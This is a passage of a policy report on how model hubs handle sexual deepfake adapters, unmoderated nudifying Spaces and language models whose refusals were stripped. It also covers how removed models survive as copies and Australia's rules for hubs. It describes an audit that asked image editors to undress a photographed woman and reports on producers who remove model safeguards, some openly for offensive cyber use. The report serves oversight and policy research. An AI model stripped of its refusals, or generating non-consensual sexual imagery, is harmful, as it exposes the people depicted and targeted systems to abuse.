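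The story came out a few weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that the Chinese government had blocked its site, which the company called "regrettable". The company had a possible business reason to avoid offending Beijing, and 404 Media asked whether it was enforcing its rules selectively. The timing is suggestive but far from proof. A more mundane explanation is that moderators act on reports, and people had reported the Xi models but not the Biden ones.

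Politicians rarely consent to satire, so a hub that enforced the consent rule consistently would also have to remove many harmless jokes about them.

### Sexual deepfakes of celebrities and politicians, 2025 and 2026

Hugging Face had a much clearer rule for sexual deepfakes, since it bans sexual content created without explicit consent. After Civitai banned models of real people, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face in July 2025. They were still up over a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025).

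Transformer, a news site that covers AI, found dozens of adapters with file names that made clear they were for generating pornographic images of female celebrities. One, which had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, was for sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Another user-made model generated videos of her, and its description referred to a film released when she was 15.

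Shortly before publishing, Transformer sent Hugging Face links to everything it had reviewed. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of the models, but others, including the video model, were still up. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines and encouraged people to report it. She did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company was looking for such models itself or why it had not acted after 404 Media's story.

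Hugging Face also had not banned the most prolific uploaders. A few accounts seem to have uploaded much of the pornographic celebrity material from Civitai, and one of their profiles mentioned the effort to archive the site. When Transformer briefly looked again after the removals, it found many more such models from the same users. Hugging Face would probably have achieved more by checking everything those accounts had uploaded than by waiting for the next list of links.

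The supply of sexual AI video is similarly concentrated. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a disproportionate share of it comes from a few models, including the Wan 2.x family, and that a few sites such as Civitai distribute most of the variants. These hubs could therefore make this material considerably harder to find if they enforced their rules consistently.

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making nude deepfakes of people in and around politics. The targets included the former official, sitting members of Congress and one of the country's top judges. None of the adapters had an age check. Transformer again sent the links to Hugging Face, which had not commented by publication.

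By the time of the 2026 article, the adapter that imitated the teenage-looking actress was gone. Most of the accounts that Transformer had identified in 2025 still existed, but some or all of their content had disappeared. Hugging Face may have kept removing models after the press lost interest, although the uploaders could have deleted some themselves. Many other tools for making sexual deepfakes of famous women were still available.

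### The AI Forensics audit, July 2026

Transformer's stories were mostly about files that people download and use elsewhere. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, looked at Spaces, which run on Hugging Face itself, so the company can switch them off for everyone. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes how the group examined the code of popular Spaces, tested the models behind some of them, and recorded what users asked for.

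On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, taking up to 100 for each. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, look for moderation in the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produced images or video. Only about 15 of them (3%) showed evidence of checking the output. Most of these used a component supplied with Stable Diffusion that returns an error if it finds explicit content in the finished image. None of the Spaces checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture.

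GLM-5.2 may have overlooked some filters, but even if it missed half of them, the share of Spaces that check their output would still be only 6%. A more serious limitation is that a Space's code does not show every safeguard. Some Spaces may send requests to an outside company with its own filters, and some models may refuse requests without any extra code.

The researchers therefore also tested models directly. They took the models behind the top image-editing Spaces in Hugging Face's default ranking and asked each one to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph. They used the same short, plainly worded request every time and did not try to trick the models. Seven of the nine models complied.

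Nine models are too few to estimate how many image editors on the site would do this, but they are the ones a visitor would be most likely to come across. WIRED, which reported the findings on 28 July, noted that they were not described as nudifying tools and were mostly advertised for general image editing. A moderator who judged them by their descriptions would have had no reason to object.

To find out what people do with such tools, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces and logged the requests for a week. These Spaces gave every user an error message instead of an image. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages, which they classified with Google's open-weight model Gemma 4. The numbers in the last column below follow from the percentages they published.

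| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all submissions | 39 |

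Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they did not market their Spaces as sexual. That holds for Spaces that do advertise nudity, but is less clear for ordinary image editors. Someone who wants to remove a background can use almost any mainstream product. People whom those products have refused may try one Space after another, so a new and unfamiliar Space could attract an unusually large share of them.

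The number of people who made the requests is also unknown because the researchers did not record accounts or internet addresses, to protect users' privacy. Removing duplicates would not exclude requests that a user reworded after getting an error, so a few people could account for many of the 789 sexual requests.

The finding about minors depends most heavily on the classifier. The researchers checked some of its answers by hand but give no error rate. If Gemma mistook an adult for a minor in only 5% of sexual requests, those errors would account for about 40 of the 53 cases. But the age is unmistakable in some of the published examples, so the problem is real even if the percentage is wrong. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that it is unclear how many of the user-submitted pictures showed real people.

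Despite these limits, the audit is good evidence that Hugging Face was relying on the makers of Spaces to add safeguards, and that very few did. It is weaker evidence of how common abuse is across the site.

The researchers also found pages on Hugging Face that compared commercial undressing services by price and quality. Some pages promoting such services disappeared after WIRED contacted Hugging Face, though WIRED could not tell whether its questions were the reason.

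### Hugging Face's answer to the audit

AI Forensics shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication and included some of the company's feedback. Hugging Face initially didn't answer many of WIRED's questions about moderation. By 30 July it had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools used safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It had also reportedly said that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

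But Paul Bouchaud, the audit's lead researcher, had told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily" filter a system's inputs and outputs. AI Forensics wants the company to install central filters for prompts, uploaded photos and generated media instead of leaving this to developers, according to Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026).

A Space can contain almost any program, so a universal filter would have to recognise images and text in whatever form each program handled them. That would be difficult, and "easily" seems too strong. But the leading image editors work in much the same way, taking a photograph and an instruction and returning a new photograph. Hugging Face could require a filter for that category, or make one a condition of free GPU time, without building a filter that works for every Space.

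Hugging Face could also test Spaces without monitoring what users send to them. On 5 August, AI Forensics updated the project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) to describe a prototype that automatically checks whether an app can generate NCII. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. This is fairly strong evidence that something can be done centrally, although Hugging Face would still have to decide what to do with general-purpose editors that failed the test.

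The audit quickly drew political attention. Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). US Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue two days after the report came out (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

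Hassan asked what review a Space had to pass before going public, what exactly prevented the company from filtering, and how someone could report a tool that had been used to make sexual images of them. She also asked how many tools capable of making NCII the company had identified, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. She set a deadline of 20 August.

### A GLM-5.3 derivative, October 2026

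The clearest documented removal of a language model stripped of its safeguards came in early October 2026, when Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3. The maker had used the model's name to advertise the removal of its refusals for "offensive cyber" (attacks on computer systems). Stokel-Walker (2026) reported the takedown on 11 November in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

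Hugging Face most likely removed the model under the ban on content designed for gaining unauthorised access to systems, but this is a guess from the model's name. The company did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed this model and left similar ones up. He does not identify anyone who complained, so it is unclear how Hugging Face came across the model or how quickly it acted.

The same account kept several other models, including another GLM-5.3 derivative modified to remove refusals. That model had nearly the same name, without the reference to offensive cyber, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Its maker claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. It may have been almost as useful to someone planning an attack as the model Hugging Face removed.

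Comparing these two models may not show how much a name matters, because they may have differed in other ways. For example, the maker could have given the removed model extra training on hacking. Hugging Face might also have been more willing to leave the other model up because it was gated.

Openly marketing a model for offensive security was not enough to get it removed. Stokel-Walker found that other producers were still doing so. One said it had built its GLM-5.3 derivative for that purpose and claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware and keyloggers. Hugging Face may have accepted these models as penetration-testing tools, but that reasoning would also apply to the removed model.

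### What the decisions have in common

Many of the known removals followed publicity. Researchers were already criticising GPT-4chan when Delangue intervened, and Hugging Face removed some of the celebrity models after Transformer contacted it. But publicity alone did not always lead to removal, since the models in 404 Media's story were still up more than a week later. Hugging Face may have responded to Transformer because it supplied links to particular models. Tousignant's request for reports "with specifics" fits this explanation, though the company may also have been reacting to a second embarrassing story.

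There is less evidence that pressure from governments leads to removals. The Chinese block is only a possible influence on the Xi decision. Hassan and El Haïry intervened after the audit had drawn press attention, so their separate effect is hard to measure.

A model's description also seems to matter. The October model's name included its purpose, as did the names of many of the celebrity adapters. This fits rules that depend mostly on a model's stated purpose, and it gives uploaders a reason to be discreet. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, who found dozens of models of named people on Hugging Face in 2026, told WIRED that the models' sample pictures tended to be suggestive without showing nudity. He suspected that uploaders had realised what might trigger moderation.

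Hugging Face seems most likely to act when somebody points to a particular page and the page itself makes the violation obvious. Openly labelled models can stay up for months if nobody complains, and a complaint about a general image editor is weaker because its page describes nothing wrong. This explanation fits most of the cases, but there are only a few, and the Xi decision suggests that other considerations can also matter.

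Hugging Face has also tended to act against individual files rather than accounts. This is reasonable when a user uploads one bad model among many good ones, but it makes less sense when an account mainly republishes sexual deepfake tools, because moderators then need a new complaint for every file.

### What published figures would add

Journalists mostly write about models that a hub has failed to remove, which makes their stories a poor guide to its overall record. Suppose Hugging Face received 10,000 valid reports in a year and acted on 9,500 within a day. Reporters could still fill several articles with the other 500, and they could write the same articles if the company had acted on only 500.

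Hugging Face does remove some tools that get no news coverage. It disabled TroglodyteDerivations' *Undress_AI*, a Space with just two likes, and replaced it with a notice that its content violated the content policy. The notice omits which part of the policy was violated, when staff disabled the Space, and whether anyone had complained, so an outsider cannot tell whether Hugging Face found the Space itself or was responding to a report.

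Counting the models that remain on a hub does not show which ones its moderators removed. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined how people use Civitai and Hugging Face to share deepfake generators, and found little earlier research on the subject. Such studies can measure what is available at a given time, but if a model later disappears, a moderator may have removed it, or its owner may have deleted it or made it private.

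Comparing counts from different searches can be even more misleading. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories in September 2025 by searching for 18 terms. Stokel-Walker's figure for July 2026, more than 6,500 safety-stripped models, covers only models with one of three labels. The lower figure therefore does not mean that Hugging Face removed 2,000 repositories.

To judge a hub's enforcement, outsiders would need to know at least how many reports it received, which rules they concerned, how many led to action, and how long that took. Separate figures for government requests would help them assess cases like Xi's. Figures for successful appeals would give some idea of how often moderators remove legitimate work, a problem that gets much less attention than their failures to remove abusive models.

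Some hubs publish partial records of what they remove. GitHub has a public repository of transparency data, from which Gorwa and Veale took their figure of 11 to 12 million monthly users in the EU in August 2023. Hugging Face did not disclose comparable user numbers at the time. GitHub also posts copyright takedown notices online, but most of what it hosts is ordinary software, so its totals are of little use for judging decisions on AI models.

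In April 2024 Civitai signed up to child-safety principles promoted by the child-protection organisation Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, and agreed to report its progress every three months. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff) says Civitai submitted its first report that July. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) covers the first full year, up to April 2025. These reports concern commitments to prevent child sexual abuse material, so they are not a general record of Civitai's removals and would not show how a hub treats a chatbot whose refusals have been removed.

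Hassan asked Hugging Face for the number of tools identified as well as the number removed, which is closer to what outsiders need. But even complete answers would cover only tools for making sexual images, not how the company treats language models whose safeguards have been removed.

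## What happens to copies after a removal

A hub can delete a file from its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded it can upload it again. A removal's effect depends on how many copies exist, where they are and how easily people can find them. Some of the best evidence comes from Civitai, which deleted tens of thousands of models of real people in 2025.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

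*Deepfakes on Demand* counted more than 34,000 downloadable models intended to make images of identifiable people. Before the ban, the overwhelming majority were on Civitai.

Pressure from payment companies led to the ban. In April 2025 Civitai prohibited several kinds of sexual content and made models of real people harder to find, hoping to satisfy its card processor, but the processor dropped the site anyway. From 23 May, users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for Buzz, the site's currency for generating images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

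Civitai announced the ban on 22 May. It called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed. The laws were probably the lesser reason, since the US act's takedown requirement for platforms did not start until May 2026 and so can hardly explain a deadline of a few days.

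After the April changes, some users set up a Discord server to save models before Civitai could delete them. By 27 May it had more than 100 members, according to Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. But Civitai cut off access to many models sooner than they expected, and one member wrote that "many thousands" could no longer be backed up.

Civitai had promised that uploaders would keep access to their own files for "a short period of time". This was a sensible way to give notice, because uploaders could retrieve their work without giving others a last chance to download it. But it didn't prevent people from downloading copies in the month between the April rules and the ban, when anyone could see where the site was heading.

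### Where the deleted models went

By July 2025 the archivists had put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. According to 404 Media, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich collected data from Civitai and found that the site had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. By those figures, about one in ten had reappeared. The true share could be higher, because 404 Media found the copies through the archivists' own search site, which may not cover everything people saved or posted elsewhere.

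The uploaders gave the copies on Hugging Face uninformative names, so a search there for a celebrity would not find them. Visitors could find them through a separate search site, outside Hugging Face's control, that described what each model did and linked to the copies.

That site also let people look up a model by its hash, which suggests that many of the copies were identical to the files Civitai had deleted. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models' hashes, so Hugging Face could have found exact copies by checking its own files against that list, without judging names or pictures. Hash lists miss most repackaged language models, but they work well for adapters that people re-upload unchanged.

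There is no public sign that Hugging Face made this comparison. It removed some of the models after Transformer sent it links.

A larger survey found that Hugging Face was still storing this kind of material a year after the ban. Using data up to 31 May 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found 23,947 image models across eight hubs whose own pages advertised a harmful use. Three quarters of them were for sexual or nude images. The survey counted a use as harmful if at least one of seven hubs bans or restricts it, so some of these models broke no rule on the site where they were found.

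One of the eight sites is an archive that lists models from other hubs and publishes no content policy. It had 8,318 of the models, including 997 that were no longer on Civitai. About a quarter of its listings pointed to files on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced these to 3,820 files in 942 repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had an empty model card or none, and only 12% had the "Not For All Audiences" label.

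Two of the repositories seemed to contain the same 9,982 files, judging by the file names. If Hugging Face had deleted one after a complaint, every file would still have been available from the other.

These figures do not show how many of the 5,000 models from July 2025 survived. Wang and colleagues searched for terms from the hubs' policies rather than people's names, and they classified only 935 models across all eight hubs as likenesses of real people. But Hugging Face could evidently have disrupted a large part of the archive by examining 424 accounts, without the cooperation of the archive's operators.

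### Whether the ban made the models harder to get

The ban caused people trouble, at least at first. A prolific maker of non-consensual images told a Telegram group that losing the models had affected them, Maiberg reported. In July 2025 a 4chan user complained that people now had to make their own celebrity adapters privately, and that adapters for two women could not be found.

That complaint appears in Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), *It Takes a Forum*, which analysed 282,154 posts from 4chan threads about making sexual images of real people. Mentions of models, adapters and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025. The researchers suggest that activity may have moved from Civitai to 4chan. This is possible, but their data start on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so they have no pre-ban figures for comparison.

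Guides in the threads linked to torrents of 156 adapters targeting 141 female celebrities, a very small collection compared with the 50,000 models Civitai deleted. Users also shared files through temporary hosting services and private encrypted groups, where they would be harder for newcomers to find.

People who could not make images themselves rarely got them from others in these threads. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for images received one in reply. Their classifier tends to miss cases, so the true number is probably higher, but most of those who asked seem not to have received an image. Losing a searchable site with thousands of ready-made models is a real obstacle for them.

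The evidence from experienced users is less encouraging. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed a different 4chan board for 41 days in early 2026 and found working links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexually explicit. Of these, 98.7% were shared through a single archive, and 63.0% of the models shared there had disappeared from their original host at least once.

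The 63% figure counts only links that still worked, and people have the most reason to link to an archive when the original has gone, so it does not measure how many deleted models survive. The result does show that someone who knows about the archive can get hundreds of deleted models. It also shows how dependent this community had become on one site, which Cui and colleagues did not name to avoid sending it more visitors.

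A ban on likeness models also does little to protect most of the people in these images. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets Cui and colleagues identified. Newer image and video tools can work from a single photograph, so there may never be a model of the victim for a hub to delete.

Little public data exists on how the ban affected Civitai's traffic. One creator's statistics showed image generation with their models settling 20% below its peak by early June, but the decline began on 8 May, two weeks before the ban. Wang and colleagues found that the number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. They take this as a sign that the April rules had little effect. The counts are even weaker evidence about the ban on depictions of real people, because it came near the end of May and did not cover most of the models they counted.

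Many Civitai users moved to a competing site, Tensor.Art. In July 2025, Tensor.Art also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies could influence the hub that users moved to, which Civitai could not do by itself. They have much less influence over an archive that sells nothing.

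### How safety-stripped language models multiply

The celebrity models survived because people deliberately saved them. People also copy safety-stripped language models that nobody is threatening to delete, because many users want a smaller version than the producer uploaded. 10a Labs measured this copying on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026.

The researchers searched for 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific producers. They then used GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 repositories into five groups.

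| Group | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original safety-stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of those models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets classed as malicious | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

Each original had about 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the distribution was very uneven. Other accounts had made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or 9.4 per model, compared with an average of 1.9 for everyone else's models.

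At least 1,055 accounts had produced an original model, and 61% of them had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts had repackaged models, but only 24% of the producers had also done so. The three accounts that repackaged the most had made 2,905, 936 and 364 copies, together 52% of the total.

The error rate in these figures is unknown because GPT-5 classified each repository once and nobody checked a sample by hand. A systematic error, such as mistaking lightly edited copies for originals, would change the ratio of copies to originals.

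10a Labs also counted repositories instead of distinct models. A redistributor may publish the same model in two formats, and both "copies" would disappear if Hugging Face closed that account. But the count leaves out ModelScope, private repositories, direct downloads and Ollama's library, so the average model probably exists in more places than the ratio suggests.

Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025, when someone released a free program that automates the removal of refusals. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month. The number of producers also rose, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

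The program does not account for all of this growth. People used it to make 54% of new originals in early 2026, or about 183 of the 338 a month. The other 155 or so are still well above the earlier 89. Some people who used the program would presumably have used another method if it had not existed, so its contribution is hard to isolate. Whatever the cause, a hub that reviews every new stripped model by hand now has almost four times as many to review.

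### What people build with the copies

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software that uses safety-stripped models. It identified 1,643 such applications among 44,705 candidates. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

The study classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or generating malware, or for content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as "ambiguous". It had no harmless category, so a tool that summarises documents counts as ambiguous if it uses a model with its safeguards removed.

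The 25% is a share of published projects and is a poor measure of how much people use them. The 1,643 applications had just over 11,600 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, or about seven each. Many are probably personal experiments. A criminal with a working tool also has little reason to publish the code.

Ollama seems very important to these applications. 43% of them mention it in their documentation, compared with 14% that mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models powers 30% of the applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's place in Ollama's library, where a developer can add it with a single command.

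New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth picked up in mid-2025, before the automated program appeared, so the later surge in new models cannot have started it. 10a Labs attributes the growth to Ollama's library becoming easier to use. That is plausible, but AI coding assistants were also making small applications of any kind much easier to write. An application that mentions Ollama also may not have got its model from Ollama's library, since Ollama can fetch files from Hugging Face too.

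### The chance that every copy disappears

A model remains available as long as one public copy does. As a simplification, suppose a model exists in n places and each copy has a 90% chance of removal, independently of the others. The chance that all of them disappear is then:

P = 0.9ⁿ

The average original model on Hugging Face has 2.4 compressed copies, so it exists in 3.4 places, counting the original. For the producer with the most copied models, the average is about 10.4 places. The table gives the chance that a model disappears completely in each case, with two other removal rates for comparison.

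| Chance of removing each copy | One place | 3.4 places | 10.4 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 33% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A hub that catches nine copies out of ten would still leave two thirds of the most copied models available somewhere. To make 90% of those models unavailable, it would have to catch 99 copies out of 100.

Using the average of 3.4 places per model makes removal look slightly less effective than it would be, because some models have more copies than others. If 60% of models existed in one place and 40% in seven, the average would still be 3.4, but 73% of the models would disappear. The survivors would mostly be models with many copies, which are likely to be the most popular.

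The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, and it can be wrong in either direction. Copies in the same account disappear together if the hub closes the account. If a hub recognises a model and deletes every version at once, ten copies are hardly safer than one. In the extreme case, where the hub either removes all the copies or misses them all, the chance that they all disappear is 90%, however many there are.

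Copies on different sites make complete removal less likely. Suppose a model is on four sites. Three each have a 90% chance of removing it, but the fourth ignores nearly all complaints and has only a 10% chance. The chance that all four copies disappear is 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 7%. Better moderation at the first three sites could raise it to 10% at most.

Removals can also lead people to make new copies, as Civitai's did. The formula treats the number of copies as fixed and leaves out copies on people's hard drives. A hub is unlikely to remove the last copy of a popular model, but it can reduce how many people come across the model without looking for it.

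### Whether redistributors are the best place to intervene

10a Labs argues that removing an original does not meaningfully reduce availability, because the copies remain. It also argues that a few redistributors account for most of the copies, and it calls redistribution "the ecosystem's narrowest point". Three redistributors made 52% of the copies, while the top 22 producers made 31% of the originals.

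It is less clear how much a hub would gain by acting on this. The table shows what would have been left if Hugging Face had deleted the largest accounts' copies and nobody had replaced them.

| Accounts removed | Copies left | Average per original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,164 | 2.4 |
| Triangle104, the second largest | 7,228 | 2.1 |
| The three largest | 3,959 | 1.1 |
| The five largest | 3,614 | 1.0 |

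Removing the five largest redistributors would still leave, on average, about one compressed copy per original, plus the original itself. Some models would lose all their copies and others would keep several. Removing five accounts instead of three makes little difference, because the remaining copies are spread over about a thousand accounts.

One of these removals has happened. The Triangle104 account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected the data for its study. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them, or why. It says that the account's 936 compressed models "continue to persist as downstream copies", but not how many of them were still available elsewhere.

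The account's closure is close to a natural experiment, so its effect would be worth checking. Someone could take the list of 936 models, search for other compressed versions of the same originals, and count how many appeared after the account closed. Suspending redistributors would achieve little if most of the models were available again within weeks, but 10a Labs would have a much stronger case if a large share never came back.

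Others could probably take over the technical work quite easily, since compressing a model does not require a GPU and the largest redistributor's 2,905 copies over about 26 months come to fewer than four a day. A new account would find it harder to replace the audience. The largest redistributor has a public request system with roughly 3,000 discussions, and its users know where to look for new releases.

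If a hub suspends a big redistributor, somebody will quickly compress its popular models again because people ask for them, but the obscure ones may have no volunteer. The suspension might therefore remove many models that hardly anyone used and leave the popular ones available.

Closing an account can also remove a lot of harmless work. The third-largest redistributor has published more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were in the study. 10a Labs puts the stripped share of that account's output at 6%, compared with 80% for the largest redistributor and 74% for Triangle104. But 364 out of 26,000 is only 1.4%, so the percentages for the other accounts may be unreliable too. Hugging Face could avoid removing most of the harmless work by deleting individual copies and barring big redistributors from repackaging models it has already removed.

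Acting early against a heavily copied producer might do more. One producer's 192 models led to 1,800 copies, more than the second- and third-largest redistributors made together. Deleting those originals now would leave the copies in place, but deleting each one within hours of upload would have given redistributors much less time to find it. Early deletion requires fast detection, and the producer could still publish elsewhere.

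For applications, Ollama's library looks like a narrower control point than any group of redistributors. One company controls it, and a single family of models in it powers 30% of the applications 10a Labs found. If that family were removed, developers could still download the files from Hugging Face, but they would lose the one-command default that many of them seem to rely on.

### Other places where copies survive

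Several hubs import models from their competitors to fill out their catalogues. Wang and colleagues found that 41% of the harmful image models in their data had been imported from another hub. On one smaller site, 93% had come from Civitai. The uploader may not know about these copies, and the importing site has no obligation to check later whether the original is still up.

A very large number of the archive's listings date from 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Everything on the archive comes from other hubs, so a bulk import by the archive seems more likely than a great many developers all deciding to move that day. Wang and colleagues instead describe a sudden migration that may reflect developers' choice of platform.

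Foreign hubs are not necessarily more permissive. Wang and colleagues found only 20 harmful image models on the Chinese hub ModelScope, compared with 10,678 on Civitai, though their search terms may have worked less well on ModelScope. A few developers try to protect their models from copying by filling their model cards with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, which may get a copy blocked if someone re-uploads it to a site that censors such phrases.

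It is harder to say how many safety-stripped language models have moved to foreign hubs, because 10a Labs did not search those hubs. Hugging Face has left so many of these models up that their producers have had little reason to go elsewhere. If it began removing them systematically, Civitai's experience suggests that people would start making backups as soon as they heard.

File-sharing services and torrents have no comparable moderation, but files expire, and a torrent stops working when nobody is sharing it. Many of the guides that Medeiros and colleagues examined were offline by the time they submitted their paper. A user who wants a particular model may have to ask in a forum or join a private group, and has to trust a stranger's description of the file.

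Uploaders who stay on the large hubs can make their models less conspicuous by choosing a neutral name, leaving the model card empty or changing the spelling of a word that moderators search for. Wang and colleagues found altered spellings in only 66 of the nearly 24,000 model names. This is probably an undercount, because their keyword search would have missed many models that were deliberately disguised.

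Producers who hide a model normally lose their audience, because strangers cannot find it either. The search site for Civitai's deleted models avoided this problem by keeping the descriptions separate from the files. Hugging Face moderators who check only the hub's own pages will see an unlabelled file, but they could use the search site to learn exactly what the file does.

Wang and colleagues recommend that when a hub removes a model, it notify other hubs and share the model's hash with them. This would have suited the Civitai case, in which one company had already identified the files and another was storing identical copies. For language models, the hubs would also need to compare weights. Neither method would work on an archive that stores its own files and whose operators do not want to take part.

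## What the law requires of model hosts

Most of what hubs do about harmful models is voluntary. Australia has written legal duties specifically for hubs, but the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom mostly treat a hub like any other website that stores other people's files, under laws written mainly with posts and pictures in mind.

### Which services Australia's standard covers

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), first let the industry draft its own code for websites and apps. It rejected the draft in May 2023 for lack of adequate safeguards, according to its *Explanatory Statement* (2024), and then wrote a standard itself. A standard is quicker to enforce than an industry code because eSafety can go straight to court over a breach. When a company breaks a code, eSafety has to order it to comply before seeking a penalty.

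eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) took effect on 22 December 2024. It defines a "model distribution platform" as an online service that meets two conditions:

- making machine learning models available is one of its purposes
- it allows users to upload models.

The company can be based anywhere, but the standard applies only to the service it provides to people in Australia. Hugging Face and Civitai meet both conditions, but a developer that publishes only its own models does not. eSafety narrowed the definition this way after consulting the industry (eSafety, *Post consultation changes to the Designated Internet Services Standard*, 2024).

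Most of a hub's duties concern child sexual exploitation material, which includes sexual or exploitative depictions and descriptions of children, and pro-terror material, which includes encouragement of terrorist acts and instructions for them. Both categories cover text as well as images, whether a person or an AI model produced them.

eSafety also reduced the duties after consultation. The draft would have let eSafety require a hub to report how many of its models could foreseeably generate child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. Companies objected that they had no feasible way to identify such models, and eSafety accepted this. A hub now has to count only the models it has found in breach of its terms. eSafety also dropped requirements for hubs to staff a safety team, invest in safety technology and assess design changes for risk.

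Hubs get another concession for models that run on their own sites. A website that generates images and lacks adequate controls normally has to test its models regularly and prevent them from producing child sexual exploitation material. A hub is not in that category, even if visitors can run its models in a browser. Hugging Face therefore has lighter duties for its Spaces than the operator of a standalone "nudify" website, although both may let a visitor upload a photograph and get back a sexual image.

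### What a hub has to do

Under section 13(3), a hub's terms of use must require anyone who uploads a model to have taken "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk of someone using it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The terms must also let the hub restrict or remove a model that someone has used in this way, and suspend or close accounts. If the hub learns that an uploader has not taken appropriate steps, it must enforce its terms. In court, it would have to produce evidence of what it did and why that was appropriate.

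Under section 15(4), a hub that learns someone has used a model for either kind of material must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. This applies even if the person downloaded the model and ran it at home. The duty depends on how the model was used, so the hub must act even if the model has a neutral name and an empty model card.

Section 15 also requires a hub to close the account of a user who repeatedly breaks its terms on these two kinds of material, and to stop that person from opening another. Hugging Face has tended to remove individual files rather than close accounts, though most of the publicly known cases involved images of adults, which this rule does not cover.

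Section 22 requires systems that "effectively" deter and disrupt attempts to use the hub for either kind of material. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) suggests blocking certain search terms, using machine learning to find suspect material, warning users, and recognising people the service has already banned. Technology is compulsory only where appropriate, partly because tools that find new material are less accurate than those that match known images.

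Under section 28, a hub has to acknowledge a complaint promptly, investigate it in good time unless it has reason to think it frivolous or malicious, and tell the complainant the outcome. Section 27 requires an easy way to complain, and allows people to report what a model generates as well as what its page displays. The section also forbids the hub from revealing a complainant's identity to other users without consent. Hugging Face's practice of opening a public discussion when somebody reports a repository seems hard to reconcile with this, unless the complainant can easily use a private channel.

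The standard does not list the "appropriate" steps. Relevant factors include how much a step would reduce the risk, whether it is proportionate, and the scale and reach of the service. eSafety could therefore expect more of Hugging Face than of a hub with a few hundred users.

The duties in sections 13 and 15 depend heavily on what hubs know, which gives them a reason not to inspect uploads closely. Sections 22 and 28 reduce this problem by requiring hubs to have preventive systems and investigate complaints. But no section requires hubs to test every upload, and hubs are exempt from ordinary file-storage services' duty to scan for known child abuse images.

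### Hugging Face's change of terms

eSafety took up the matter with Hugging Face after finding that Australians had downloaded models from hubs like it and used them to create child sexual exploitation material. Some of the images depicted real children and survivors of abuse. In November 2025, eSafety (2025) announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms in response to its concerns.

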